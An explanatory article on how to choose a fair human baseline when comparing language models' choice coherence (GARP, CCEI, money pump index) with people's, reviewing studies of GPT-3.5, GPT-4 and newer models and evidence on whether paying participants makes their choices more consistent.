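# Choosing a fair human baseline for AI coherence

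## What is compared when a model is called more coherent than people?

In the study of decisions, coherence is the degree to which a set of choices or judgements could come from one stable ranking or one set of beliefs. Economists have long measured it in people, mostly by giving them budgets to spend and looking for purchases that contradict one another. More recently, researchers have given the same tasks to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the scores. For example, *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-3.5 chose more consistently than people did in a budget experiment.

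Researchers who call a model more coherent than people are comparing the model's coherence score with a human one. Both depend on which contradictions the researchers looked for and how they scored them. The human score also depends on who the people were, what they stood to gain and how long they had to decide.

Neither number measures accuracy or good values. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and aims.

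### Different ways of being consistent

The oldest requirement is that choices between different things not form a cycle. Someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A has a preference cycle, which no ranking of the three options can produce. If this person owns A, a trader can charge a small fee to swap it for C, another to swap C for B and a third to swap B for A, after which the person owns what they started with and has less money. Economists call such requirements axioms, meaning conditions that a whole set of choices must meet together.

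Inconsistent probability judgements can also lead to a sure loss. A forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain also at 60 per cent should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and for another that pays $1 if it stays dry. A forecaster who buys both pays $1.20 and gets back $1, whatever the weather. Andrews cites a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti that a set of probabilities avoids such sure losses exactly when it satisfies the laws of probability.

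A separate measure, repeat consistency, is how often a person or model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. For a model, it depends heavily on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. At temperature 0, the answers are close to deterministic, so a near-perfect repeat score mostly reflects the setting.

An answer can also stay the same when the question is repeated but change when the researcher rewords the question or reorders the options. A model that always picks the first option has perfect repeat consistency while the order is fixed, but it picks a different option when the order is reversed. Similarly, a chooser can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A every time it is asked, so it has repeat consistency but is not coherent.

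In practice, a single test can mix disorderly preferences, noise and sensitivity to wording. A standard budget test presents each budget once, so if a person wavers on a question, this can only show up as a contradiction between answers to different questions. Andrews recommends giving a model the same formal problem in several wordings and counting any contradiction between the answers as a violation of the axioms. Two studies that both report "violations" may therefore have measured different mixtures of the three. Noise also doesn't always show up in the score. When Chen and colleagues raised GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 1, its consistency across budgets stayed about the same, but some of the preferences they estimated from its choices became more scattered.

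The other test condition that matters is the reasoning a model writes before answering. According to Andrews, Tak and colleagues found that models that write more reasoning comply better with the axioms of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under risk.

Agreement between people doesn't measure any one person's coherence, because two people can each choose consistently and agree on nothing. Suppose two goods cost 1 and 2 on Monday and 2 and 1 on Tuesday, and each shopper has 100 to spend each day. Ann, who likes the second good, buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second on Monday, then 20 and 60 on Tuesday. Ben, who likes the first, buys 60 and 20 on Monday, then 40 and 20 on Tuesday. Each shopper's choices are consistent, but no single ranking can explain Ann's Monday purchases combined with Ben's Tuesday purchases.

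*The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) gives an example with two shoppers who are each coherent. If each day's purchase is drawn at random from one of the two, a quarter of the resulting synthetic shoppers are incoherent. Pooled answers from a crowd can therefore look incoherent even when every person in it is coherent. The same problem can arise with a model that plays different characters in different prompts, so Andrews advises researchers to fix one role for each batch of questions and test consistency only within that batch.

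### Scoring purchases

In the budget test, a buyer who chooses one bundle of goods when another cost no more reveals a preference for the first. These comparisons can form chains, as when a buyer reveals a preference for one bundle over a second and, on another occasion, for the second over a third. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that if a chain leads from bundle x down to bundle y, the buyer never chose y when x cost strictly less.

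The economist Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them, meaning a continuous numerical scale of satisfaction on which more is better. GARP is therefore the only condition to test, and testing it doesn't require knowing the buyer's tastes.

The synthetic shopper described above has 100 to spend. At prices (1, 2), the shopper buys the bundle (20, 40) when (40, 20) would have cost only 80, so the shopper must prefer (20, 40). At prices (2, 1), the shopper buys (40, 20) when (20, 40) would have cost only 80, which implies the opposite preference. These contradictory preferences violate GARP.

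GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so most studies measure how badly choices fail it with Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The calculation applies the same factor *e*, between 0 and 1, to every budget and counts a rejected bundle as affordable only if it cost no more than *e* times what the buyer spent. The smaller *e* is, the fewer comparisons remain. The CCEI is the largest *e* (strictly, the upper limit of such values) at which there are no contradictions. The shopper's two rejected bundles each cost 80 per cent of the budget, so the contradiction persists at every *e* above 0.80 and disappears at 0.80, which makes the CCEI 0.80.

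Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret a CCEI of 0.80 as cost inefficiency, meaning that the buyer spends more than the buyer's own targets require. On this reading, for some utility function, the buyer could never have got a better bundle than the chosen one while spending 20 per cent less. Many papers say, less carefully, that the buyer "wastes" 20 per cent of income. Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste presupposes some level of well-being that the buyer could have reached for less money, and that no single utility function fits these choices. Dziewulski (2020), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, offers a psychological reading, in which the index reflects how different two bundles must be before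 the buyer can tell them apart.

Echenique's more damaging point is that the CCEI can rank people wrongly, which Andrews accepts as a limitation of the measure. Echenique imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches between his every period. Most observers would call Alice steadier, yet both have a CCEI of 0.80 because the index depends on how hard the contradictions are to break, not on how often they occur.

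The main alternative is the money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum devised. It measures how much money a trader could extract from the shopper's contradictory choices. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (Kader, 2026) explains the logic in terms of upgrades. The shopper paid 100 for (20, 40) when (40, 20) cost 80, and so values the upgrade from (40, 20) to (20, 40) at 20 or more. At the other prices, the shopper values the reverse upgrade at 20 or more. A trader who sells both upgrades for 20 each collects 40 and leaves the shopper with the same goods. Dividing 40 by the total spending of 200 gives an index of 0.20.

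The two measures do not always mirror each other as they do here. Echenique gives another pair of purchases in which, scaled to a budget of 100, the rejected bundles cost 50 and 80. The CCEI is again 0.80, because breaking the weaker of the two links is enough. The money pump adds both gaps, 50 and 20, and divides by the total budget of 200 to give 0.35. A third measure, the Houtman-Maks index, is the largest share of a person's choices that are consistent with one another. The table compares these cases, and the figures in its last two columns are calculated from the choices described.

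| Chooser | CCEI | Money pump index, two-step cycles | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper in the worked example | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Echenique's two-purchase buyer | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Alice, who strays once in ten periods | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Bob, who switches every period | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The money pump index does not separate Alice from Bob either, at least when researchers average over two-step cycles, as they often do. It is also hard to compute for people with many contradictions, because they have many cycles. By Kader's count, 25 purchases allow more than a trillion possible cycles of ten steps alone. Researchers therefore usually average over short cycles, and Kader's sampling method, applied to 396 households whose supermarket purchases violate GARP, suggests that they lose little by doing so. Andrews adds that the index can jump when a purchase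 changes only slightly. But the index is positive exactly when GARP fails, whereas the CCEI can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one.

Echenique advises reporting several measures together. This seems the minimum for comparing a model with people, because a model that makes one large error and a person who is constantly inconsistent could get the same CCEI score.

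### The floor that random choosers set

A high score means little if the test was easy. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, compare the problem to a ten-question multiple-choice exam that a student might pass by guessing. The worked example has only two budget lines, and on each, only the third that lies inside the other budget can contribute to a contradiction. A chooser who picks a point on each line at random will therefore violate GARP with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and will get a perfect score eight times out of nine.

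The usual safeguard is to simulate random choosers on the same budgets the study uses. The idea goes back to the economist Gary Becker in 1962, and Stephen Bronars made it a standard check in 1987. A computer draws a random point on every budget line, scores the choices as if a person had made them, and repeats this many times. The test's power is the share of simulated choosers who fail it, and their average score is the floor against which to compare everyone else's.

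Andreoni and colleagues did this for two experiments with human subjects. One tested generosity by having people divide money between themselves and a partner. The other tested choices between gambles and used more budgets.

| Experiment | Random choosers who violate GARP | Their mean CCEI | People who violate GARP | Their mean CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generosity | 75% | 0.88 | 9% | 0.998 |
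| Gambles | 91% | 0.82 | 44% | 0.98 |

In the second experiment, random choice produces a CCEI of 0.82. The usable part of the scale runs from that floor to 1, and differences in the second decimal place can matter there. The floor also changes with the set of budgets, so scores from different experiments cannot be compared directly. Chen and colleagues used 25 budgets for GPT-3.5 and for their human subjects, and found that 99.9 per cent of random choosers violate GARP on them, so the test is demanding by this standard.

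Random choice is nonetheless a weak baseline. People do not spread their purchases evenly along a budget line, and Andreoni and colleagues note that if the budgets cross far from where people actually choose, the test will miss incoherent choosers no matter how often random ones fail it. They propose building the simulated choosers from purchases that subjects made. *Are consumers rational?* (Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues, 2021) reverses the burden of proof by using random behaviour as the null hypothesis, so that consumers count as approximately rational only if their choices are too orderly to be plausibly random.

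Neither device detects a mechanical rule. Someone who spends every budget entirely on the first good hardly considers the prices, yet satisfies GARP on any set of budgets, with a CCEI of 1. Language models could plausibly follow rules like this, so it is worth checking, as Chen and colleagues did, that purchases of a good fall when its price rises.

### Why a human score, and which one

The axioms already supply a standard, since a fully coherent chooser has a CCEI of 1, so on one view no human comparison is needed. Andrews's own proposal checks a model against the axioms using only the model's answers. But scores below 1 are hard to interpret. Echenique asks whether a CCEI of 0.8 is good or bad and finds no answer in the theory. Hal Varian, who did much to bring these tests into use, suggested a cut-off of 0.95 for "sentimental reasons" and acknowledged that it had no real basis.

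A human score on the same budgets makes a model's score easier to interpret. If people in the gambles experiment average 0.98 and random choosers 0.82, then a model at 0.90 is about halfway between chance and people. The comparison also controls for some quirks of the design, because the people and the model face the same prices and have the same opportunities to choose inconsistently. Someone considering handing a decision to a model also wants to know how it would compare with whoever decides now, who is not a perfect utility maximizer either.

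That last reason already suggests that the choice of people matters. Researchers collect human scores under some baseline condition, which has four parts:

- payment: whether the choices are incentivized, so that the person may actually receive what they chose, or hypothetical;
- sample: who the people are, for instance students, professionals or a cross-section of the public;
- time: whether they give a one-shot answer or a deliberate one, with room to reflect and revise;
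- format: how many budgets and goods they face, in what words and on what kind of screen.

*Who Is (More) Rational?*, by Choi, Kariv and colleagues, describes a typical laboratory version. In each of 25 rounds, the computer drew a budget line at random and the subject divided tokens between a blue account and a red one. Other experimenters have used quite different tasks. Andreoni and colleagues review a study by Reinhard Sippel in which 57 per cent of subjects violated GARP over ten budgets and eight goods, and another in which 30 per cent did so over five budgets and six varieties of orange juice. These two studies differ in several respects, so the gap between their violation rates cannot be attributed to any one difference.

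Even the same person's consistency score can differ between settings. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain for a token task with 22 decisions and real payment. They also scored two years of each customer's meat and vegetable purchases in the same way. The two sets of scores were uncorrelated on the CCEI and on the three other indices they tried. Scores on different laboratory tasks were moderately correlated, so they are not just noise. The supermarket purchases were more random and varied with the season, the time of day and the discounts on offer, whereas consistency in the token task was associated with cognitive ability and with practice over the rounds. A shopper's score in the token task therefore cannot be used to judge whether a model chooses more coherently than that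 shopper does in the supermarket.

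## What have direct comparisons of models and people found, and which people did they use?

Few studies have given the same budgets to a language model and a group of people. In the best-known one, Chen and colleagues compared GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with 347 American adults in 2023. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-3.5, so the finding about AI is out of date, but researchers still use the human scores to judge newer models.

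### GPT-3.5 against 347 Americans

The task was to divide 100 points between two goods at prices that changed from round to round. Twenty-five rounds gave one CCEI score. Chen and colleagues used the task in four domains:

- risk: two assets, of which only one would pay out, with a 50 per cent chance for each;
- time: money today and money a month later;
- social: money for the chooser and money for a stranger;
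- food: meat and tomatoes.

The researchers told the model to act as "a human decision maker" and to choose what it liked most. They ran each domain 100 times at temperature 0, for a total of 10,000 choices.

The participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service for research, in a sample designed to represent the US population. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three question formats: the standard one, one with reworded prices and one with a list of options. The observation counts in the paper imply groups of 115, 111 and 121. Each person made 100 choices across all four domains. The median person took 30.5 minutes, including time spent on instructions, which is an average of at most 18 seconds per choice and left little time to deliberate. Participants also had to answer comprehension questions, and the instructions warned that anyone who got them wrong might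 not be able to continue. If the researchers enforced this, they removed some of the least attentive participants and probably raised the human score.

Everyone received $6, and one person in 30 also received a bonus based on one of their choices, picked at random. If that choice was in the risk, time or social domain, the researchers carried it out as described. If it was a food choice, they paid a fixed $50 whatever the person had chosen, and they had told participants in advance that the food tasks were hypothetical. The human baseline is therefore incentivized in only three of the four domains, and the stakes there were small. Any single choice had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of being the one that counted and could pay no more than $100, so it was worth at most about 3 cents on average.

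The model scored higher than people in all four domains. The table shows the mean scores in the standard format and the share of choosers with no GARP violation. The human shares are calculated from the paper's analysis of the test's power.

| Domain | GPT-3.5, mean CCEI | People, mean CCEI | GPT-3.5 runs with no violation | People with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.998 | 0.980 | 95% | 61% |
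| Time | 0.997 | 0.985 | 89% | 79% |
| Social | 0.997 | 0.967 | 81% | 52% |
| Food | 0.999 | 0.963 | 92% | 43% |

The apparent size of the model's lead depends on the column. Random choosers average about 0.72 on these budgets. People covered between 87 and 95 per cent of the distance from random choice to perfect consistency, and the model covered about 99 per cent, so the difference is modest by that measure. But fewer than half of the people made the food choices without a contradiction, compared with 92 of the model's 100 runs, though people's contradictions were usually small.

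People scored lowest in the food domain, the only one in which choices were hypothetical. This doesn't show that the lack of payment lowered their scores, because the goods also differed between domains, and people scored almost as low in the social domain, where their choices could be carried out.

Two checks support the result in the standard format. First, the model also scored better than people on the money pump, Houtman-Maks and minimum cost indices. Second, its choices responded to prices, so it was not following a mechanical rule that ignored them. Chen and colleagues measured how closely the relative quantities each chooser bought tracked relative prices, on a scale where -1 means a higher relative price always goes with a smaller relative purchase. The model averaged between -0.95 and -0.99 across the four domains, and people between -0.67 and -0.83.

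The model's 100 runs were, in effect, 100 observations of one chooser, while the 115 people were each observed once. The researchers built synthetic choosers by mixing choices from different runs, as Andreoni and colleagues had done with people. Between 8 and 26 per cent of the choosers they built from the model's runs violated GARP, compared with at least 95 per cent of those they built from people. Mixing the runs caused fewer violations because the model's preferences were nearly the same in each run. The small p-values therefore show that this model, with this prompt, was more consistent than the average person in the sample, but they are weak evidence about models in general.

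The make-up of the human sample mattered somewhat. Non-white participants, who made up 23 per cent of the sample, scored 0.031 lower than white participants with the other recorded characteristics held constant. Participants under 25 scored 0.014 lower than those in the middle age group, though the evidence for this is weaker. Sex and education made no detectable difference. These differences come from one online sample, and the recorded characteristics explained very little of the variation between people. Doubling the share of non-white participants would have lowered the human mean by about 0.007, less than a third of the model's average lead.

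Chen and colleagues also compared GPT-3.5 with 19 earlier studies of people, whose mean scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.99 and averaged 0.918. GPT-3.5 scored well above that average in the standard format, but the earlier studies used different budgets and different groups of people, and some scored grocery purchases instead of answers in an experiment.

### The same budgets in other words

In the standard format, the researchers gave each price as the amount one point would buy, for example 0.8 dollars from asset A. In the reworded format, they gave the same price as the number of points needed to buy one dollar, 1.25 in this example, so the budget did not change. In the options format, they listed 11 bundles from the budget line and asked for the best one.

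Both changes sharply lowered the model's score. Human scores fell much less, as Chen and colleagues note in a summary of the work. The paper plots the human results for each domain and gives the average drop across all four, which was 0.027 with reworded prices and 0.009 with options. The second drop was too small to distinguish from zero. The human scores in the table are the standard human mean of 0.974 minus these drops.

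| | Standard | Reworded prices | List of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, risk | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| GPT-3.5, time | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| GPT-3.5, social | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| GPT-3.5, food | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |
| GPT-3.5, mean of the four | 0.998 | 0.844 | 0.851 |
| People in the same format, mean of the four | 0.974 | 0.947 | 0.965 |
| Who leads, against these people | GPT-3.5 | People | People |
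| Who leads, against the average earlier study (0.918) | GPT-3.5 | People | People |
| Who leads, against the lowest earlier study (0.81) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 |

The model scored 0.024 higher than people in the standard format, but 0.103 lower with reworded prices and 0.114 lower with a list of options. People probably scored higher than the model in every domain in both of these other formats. The model's best score in either one was 0.908, for choices over time from a list of options. To fall below that, people would have had to lose 0.077 from their standard score in that domain, but their average loss with a list of options was only 0.009.

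The model is still more consistent on average in all three formats than the least consistent group of people in the literature. It is less consistent than that group in two individual cases, social choices with reworded prices and food choices from a list.

In the standard format, the model's score held steady at higher temperatures once the researchers discarded answers that did not address the question (4.7 per cent of answers at a temperature of 0.5 and 9.8 per cent at 1). Telling the model to act as a woman, a child, an elderly person or someone with only an elementary education also left its scores about the same.

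It is unclear why the other formats made GPT-3.5 so much less consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that it fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as an equal split when the prices looked unfamiliar, or all-or-nothing answers when it was given a list. This can explain only part of the effect, because a buyer who follows one such rule, always splitting the points the same way, never violates GARP. GPT-3.5 must have contradicted itself by switching between rules or departing from them.

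The model may also have misread the prices. A larger number means a better deal in the standard format but a worse one in the reworded format. In the social domain with reworded prices, the model's purchases of a good tended to rise slightly with its relative price, as would be expected if it sometimes confused the two formats. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the model converted the prices correctly in its sample answers to their comprehension questions.

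### GPT-4 against people from an earlier study

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, gave GPT-4 a version of the task from *Who Is (More) Rational?* and compared its results with those of the 1,182 people Choi and colleagues had tested for that paper. The goods were again two assets, only one of which would pay. The researchers ran the task 300 times and told the model that one round would count for payment. GPT-4 averaged 0.998, and the people averaged 0.881.

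The people and the model saw different versions of the task. Choi and colleagues had shown people a budget line on a graph and let them pick a point on it. Kim and colleagues described each budget to the model in words, as 100 points to invest at stated returns. Part of the gap may reflect how hard the graph was to use or how carefully people chose points on it. The model also received the same 25 budgets in every run, while a computer drew the people's budgets at random.

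Comparing these people with the Americans in the earlier study tells us more than comparing them with GPT-4. Both groups made 25 choices between two risky assets with similar ranges of possible returns, but one group averaged 0.980 and the other 0.881. This 0.099 gap is more than five times the 0.018 by which GPT-3.5 beat the Americans on the same kind of choice. The groups differed in who they were, how they saw the task and what screening they went through, so we cannot tell from the data which of these caused the gap.

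The human scores also vary widely, which an average doesn't show. The median score among the 1,182 people was 0.930, well above their mean, because a minority with very low scores pulled the mean down. One person in 20 scored 0.596 or less, but a quarter scored at least 0.997, as good as a typical GPT-4 run. With reworded prices, GPT-3.5 scored 0.901 on risk. A researcher using these people as the baseline could report either that GPT-3.5 scored above the human mean or that more than half of the people did better than GPT-3.5.

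Selecting people with typical tastes can lower the baseline further. For one analysis, Kim and colleagues kept only the 322 people whose estimated attitudes to risk and to disappointment both fell in the middle half of the range, and called them the representative sample. Their mean CCEI was 0.833, against 0.881 for everyone, so using them as the baseline would understate average consistency. This is probably because people with extreme estimates often follow a simple rule, such as putting everything on the asset with the higher return, and simple rules produce few contradictions.

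GPT-4's lead over people was clearer on a stricter test, where their scores hardly overlapped, than on the CCEI, where many people matched it. A chooser can have a CCEI of 1 and still pick a gamble that is plainly worse than another on offer, so the researchers also measured how far each set of choices was from maximizing expected utility, where 0 means a perfect fit. GPT-4 averaged 0.106 and people averaged 3.006. At least 95 per cent of the model's runs scored 0.184 or lower, while about 95 per cent of people scored 0.550 or higher.

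Kim and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as an adviser. They showed it 25 choices one person had made and asked it to recommend choices for that person on 25 new budgets. Its recommendations averaged 0.970, below the average for its own choices but above the average for the people it was advising. However, it repeated some of the people's mistakes. For example, one person chose some options that were clearly worse than others available, and the model recommended similar options.

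### Newer models against the same Americans

In the most recent of these comparisons, *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on the risk and social tasks. They recruited no new people and used the human scores that Chen and colleagues had collected in the standard format two years earlier.

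The models followed a procedure close to the human one. Each model answered one question at a time, could see its earlier answers, and was told that one round would be picked for payment. Each model completed the 25 rounds 100 times at its developer's default temperature.

| | Risk, standard | Social, standard | Risk, list of options | Social, list of options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
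| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.902 | 0.916 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953 | 0.968 | 0.853 | 0.936 |
| People | 0.980 | 0.967 | not reported separately | not reported separately |

In the standard format, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the Americans in both domains. Qwen scored higher than them on social choices and matched them on risk. Llama matched them on social choices but scored lower on risk. Its 0.953 on risk is below the Americans' 0.980 but above the 0.881 of the people in the GPT-4 comparison. Wang and colleagues' review of earlier experiments also gives 0.881 and 0.980 as the ends of the human range for such tasks, so Llama could be judged more or less coherent than people depending on which end of that range a researcher compared it with.

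Unlike GPT-3.5, the two large models did not lose consistency when they chose from a list of options. The two small models did, and both scored below 0.965, the average for people across all four domains when they chose from a list. This comparison is approximate because the models had 21 options and the people had 11. Wang and colleagues do not report a variation with reworded prices, so it is unclear whether newer models still have that weakness.

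Putting all 25 budgets in a single prompt had an even larger effect on the small models. Qwen's score on risk fell from 0.980 to 0.739 and Llama's score on social choices fell from 0.968 to 0.756, while the large models stayed at 0.999 or above. People had answered the questions one by one, so there is no human score for this format. Comparing single-prompt scores with the human scores would make the small models look far less coherent than they were when they also answered one question at a time.

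Wang and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. They repeatedly drew one score from a model and one from a person, then asked which was more likely under the human distribution. All four models passed and random choosers failed. This is a weak test for a highly consistent model, because perfect scores are common among people. In the American sample, 61 per cent had no violation on risk. A single score of 1 therefore does not distinguish a model from a person, but 100 runs that nearly all score 1 would.

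### What the comparisons leave open

The table brings the human arms together. In the rows for Chen and colleagues, the scores are means over the four domains.

| Study | Model | People | Payment | Format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, standard | GPT-3.5 | 115 from a representative US online sample | $6, plus a bonus for 1 in 30; food hypothetical | Same text for both | Model leads, 0.998 to 0.974 |
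| Chen and colleagues, reworded prices | GPT-3.5 | 111 from the same sample | The same | Same text for both | People lead, 0.947 to 0.844 |
| Chen and colleagues, options | GPT-3.5 | 121 from the same sample | The same | Same 11-option format for both | People lead, 0.965 to 0.851 |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-4 | 1,182 tested by Choi and colleagues | That of the original study | Graph for people, text for the model | Model leads, 0.998 to 0.881 |
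| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 | The 115 Americans, reused | As in the original study | Similar text for both | Models lead on risk and social choices |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | The 115 Americans, reused | As in the original study | Similar text for both | Qwen leads on social choices; Llama trails on risk; otherwise no clear difference |

Only Chen and colleagues collected human data specifically to compare with a model's. They gave people and the model the same budgets and wording, and the participants' payment could depend on their choices. No published study appears to have done the same with a current model. When Andrews reviewed the evidence in August 2026, he still described the comparison between people and GPT-3.5. Claims about how today's models compare with people on these tests therefore rest on human scores from 2023 or earlier.

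Repeating the standard test with a current model would probably add little. The large models in the 2025 comparison already scored between 0.994 and 1.000 on it, so a different human baseline could change the size of their lead over people but could hardly reverse it. The choice of people would matter more on a test that good models can still fail.

Adding goods is one way to make the test harder. Andrews points out that the existing comparisons use only two goods and relatively few budgets, and expects richer settings to expose more violations. There is a mathematical reason to agree, because with three or more goods, every pair of purchases can look consistent while a chain of three or more forms a cycle. This cannot happen with two goods, so the existing experiments could not have detected this kind of incoherence in a model or a person.

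Assigning a model a role may also make the tests harder, but the evidence conflicts. Wang and colleagues assigned their models various occupations and demographic identities and found no effect on consistency, in line with the earlier result for GPT-3.5. But Andrews cites work by Wen (2025) in which telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. The studies may differ in their tasks, models or prompts, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on all three, as well as on the model version. A human score from one two-good experiment is a poor guide to how people would do on these harder tests, so researchers who want to compare a current model with people on them will need to collect new human data.

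## Do people choose more consistently when real money is at stake?

Anyone who collects new human scores has to decide whether to pay people according to their choices. Experimental economists nearly always do, while psychologists often ask for hypothetical choices. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, traces the economists' habit to worries that people choose differently and less carefully when nothing is at stake.

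Only the second worry bears directly on a coherence score. A buyer who always spends the same share of the budget on the first good never violates GARP, whether that share is 60 or 40 per cent. If payment moves someone from 60 to 40 per cent, their purchases change a lot but their CCEI stays at 1. A buyer whose share jumps between 20 and 80 per cent from round to round will probably violate GARP, even if the share averages 50 per cent. An experiment that compares only average choices with and without payment can therefore find a large effect when coherence hasn't changed, or no effect when it has improved.

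### What payment does to average choices

Most of the evidence is about average answers. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 36 studies that compared hypothetical with real stakes. According to Fitzgerald, 26 of the 36 found that the typical answer changed on at least one measure. Camerer and Hogarth listed only nine experiments in which payment changed how much the answers varied or how well they converged, usually making them less variable.

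How much real money changes people's choices, and in which direction, depends on the subject. Depending on the meta-analysis, the amounts people say they would pay for public goods such as environmental services exceed real payments by 35 to 200 per cent. Charles Holt and Susan Laury found in 2002 that people avoided risk more as real stakes rose, though some other experiments with gambles found no effect of payment. For choices between money now and money later, *Paid and hypothetical time preferences are the same* (2023), by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, found no significant difference between paid and hypothetical choices in how steeply people discounted later money, or in how much this varied from person to person.

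Janas, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing It All Back Home*, ran one of the largest tests, with 3,000 people recruited to represent the US population. They told 2,000 that their answers could earn a bonus and the other 1,000 that any sums were hypothetical. In one task, participants thought of a number from 1 to 10, saw a random number and reported whether the two matched. A match was worth $20 and a miss $10, and nobody could check whether a report was true. Honest reporting would produce matches 10 per cent of the time. With payment, 31.4 per cent claimed a match, compared with 18.6 per cent without it. Payment also reduced the share who chose to compete for a prize from 57.2 to 48.1 per cent.

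None of these figures measure whether anyone's answers contradicted each other. But Janas and colleagues also found that people who could earn a bonus spent between a third and a half more time per word on the instructions, and solved about half a puzzle more on a nine-item reasoning test. If the extra attention carries over to choices, it could make them less noisy.

### Do unpaid people contradict themselves more?

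In *On the (Ir)Relevance of Monetary Incentives in Risk Preference Elicitation Experiments*, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2020) directly measured contradictions in people's choices. Their 1,727 participants were private investors recruited from a German bank's customers, professional investors from European financial firms, and students in Innsbruck. They randomly assigned participants to receive either a flat fee or a fee plus the proceeds of one of their decisions.

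One of the four tasks was Holt and Laury's list of ten choices between two gambles. Gamble A paid €24 or €19.20, and gamble B paid €46.40 or €1.20 (students faced a quarter of these sums). The chance of the higher prize was 10 per cent in the first choice and rose by 10 percentage points each time, until both gambles paid the higher prize for certain. Each step makes B more attractive relative to A, so someone who maximizes expected utility switches from A to B at some point, later if they are more cautious, and never switches back.

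Payment made students and professional investors somewhat more cautious on this list, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the other ten comparisons between paid and unpaid groups, average risk-taking did not differ significantly. Overall, 15 per cent of participants contradicted themselves by switching back and forth. The share was about 7 per cent among both students and professionals, and 23 per cent among private investors. Payment did not detectably change this share in any of the three groups. It also did not change how steady each person's attitude to risk was across the four tasks. The journal version, Hackethal, Kirchler and colleagues (2023), also reports no significant differences.

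This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. If the 821 private investors in the analysis were split evenly, the margin of error on the difference in their rate of contradictions is about 6 percentage points. The result was not significant, so the observed difference was smaller than this margin, but the true difference could be nearly twice the margin, or 12 points at most. The list is also an easy test because its choices run in order, which helps people see where to switch, while the rounds of a budget task have no such order.

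Another kind of consistency is choosing what you said you liked. Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, had people rate snack foods from 0 to 4 and then choose between pairs of them. Everyone could receive a food they had chosen. For only some participants, the ratings also mattered, because the computer might draw two foods and give them the one they had rated higher.

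| | Ratings unpaid | Ratings paid | Stated prices, paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory: choices that matched the ratings | 78.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% |
| Online: choices that matched the ratings | 73.6% | 73.2% | 71.3% |

Paying for the ratings did not make them a better guide to later choices. The unpaid group's ratings matched their later choices slightly better in both experiments, though the differences are well within the margin of error. Going by the standard errors, payment could have improved the match by at most 2 or 3 percentage points.

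In the last column, people stated the most they would pay for each food, and bought it if a randomly drawn price was no higher than that amount. Economists like this method because people do best by stating their true maximum, but it gave the lowest match. Hascher and colleagues attribute this partly to how people used the scale. Their stated prices were bunched together, so small changes could reverse the order of two foods. A payment scheme can lower a measured consistency score even if participants take it seriously.

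Payment also cannot correct a mistake that people don't know they are making. In *Cognitive Biases: Mistakes or Missing Stakes?* (2023), Enke and colleagues gave people reasoning tasks first without payment and then again with either low or high real stakes. One task tested whether people neglect base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with, when they judge a probability. Fitzgerald reports that the number of correct answers did not differ significantly between real and hypothetical stakes on this task, on a test of reasoning about contingencies, or on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. These tasks measure accuracy, but the base-rate task also bears on coherence because its correct answer follows from the laws of probability.

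In older experiments on gambles, payment did make choices more consistent. These experiments tested the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Suppose someone prefers $5 for sure to an 80 per cent chance of $7. If both chances are divided by four, the axiom requires the same person to prefer a 25 per cent chance of $5 to a 20 per cent chance of $7. Many people switch, a pattern known as the Allais paradox. Burke, Carter and colleagues (1996) found significantly fewer violations with real gambles than with hypothetical ones, as Glenn Harrison had two years earlier. However, a person who switches may still have one stable ranking of gambles, so this axiom is stricter than GARP.

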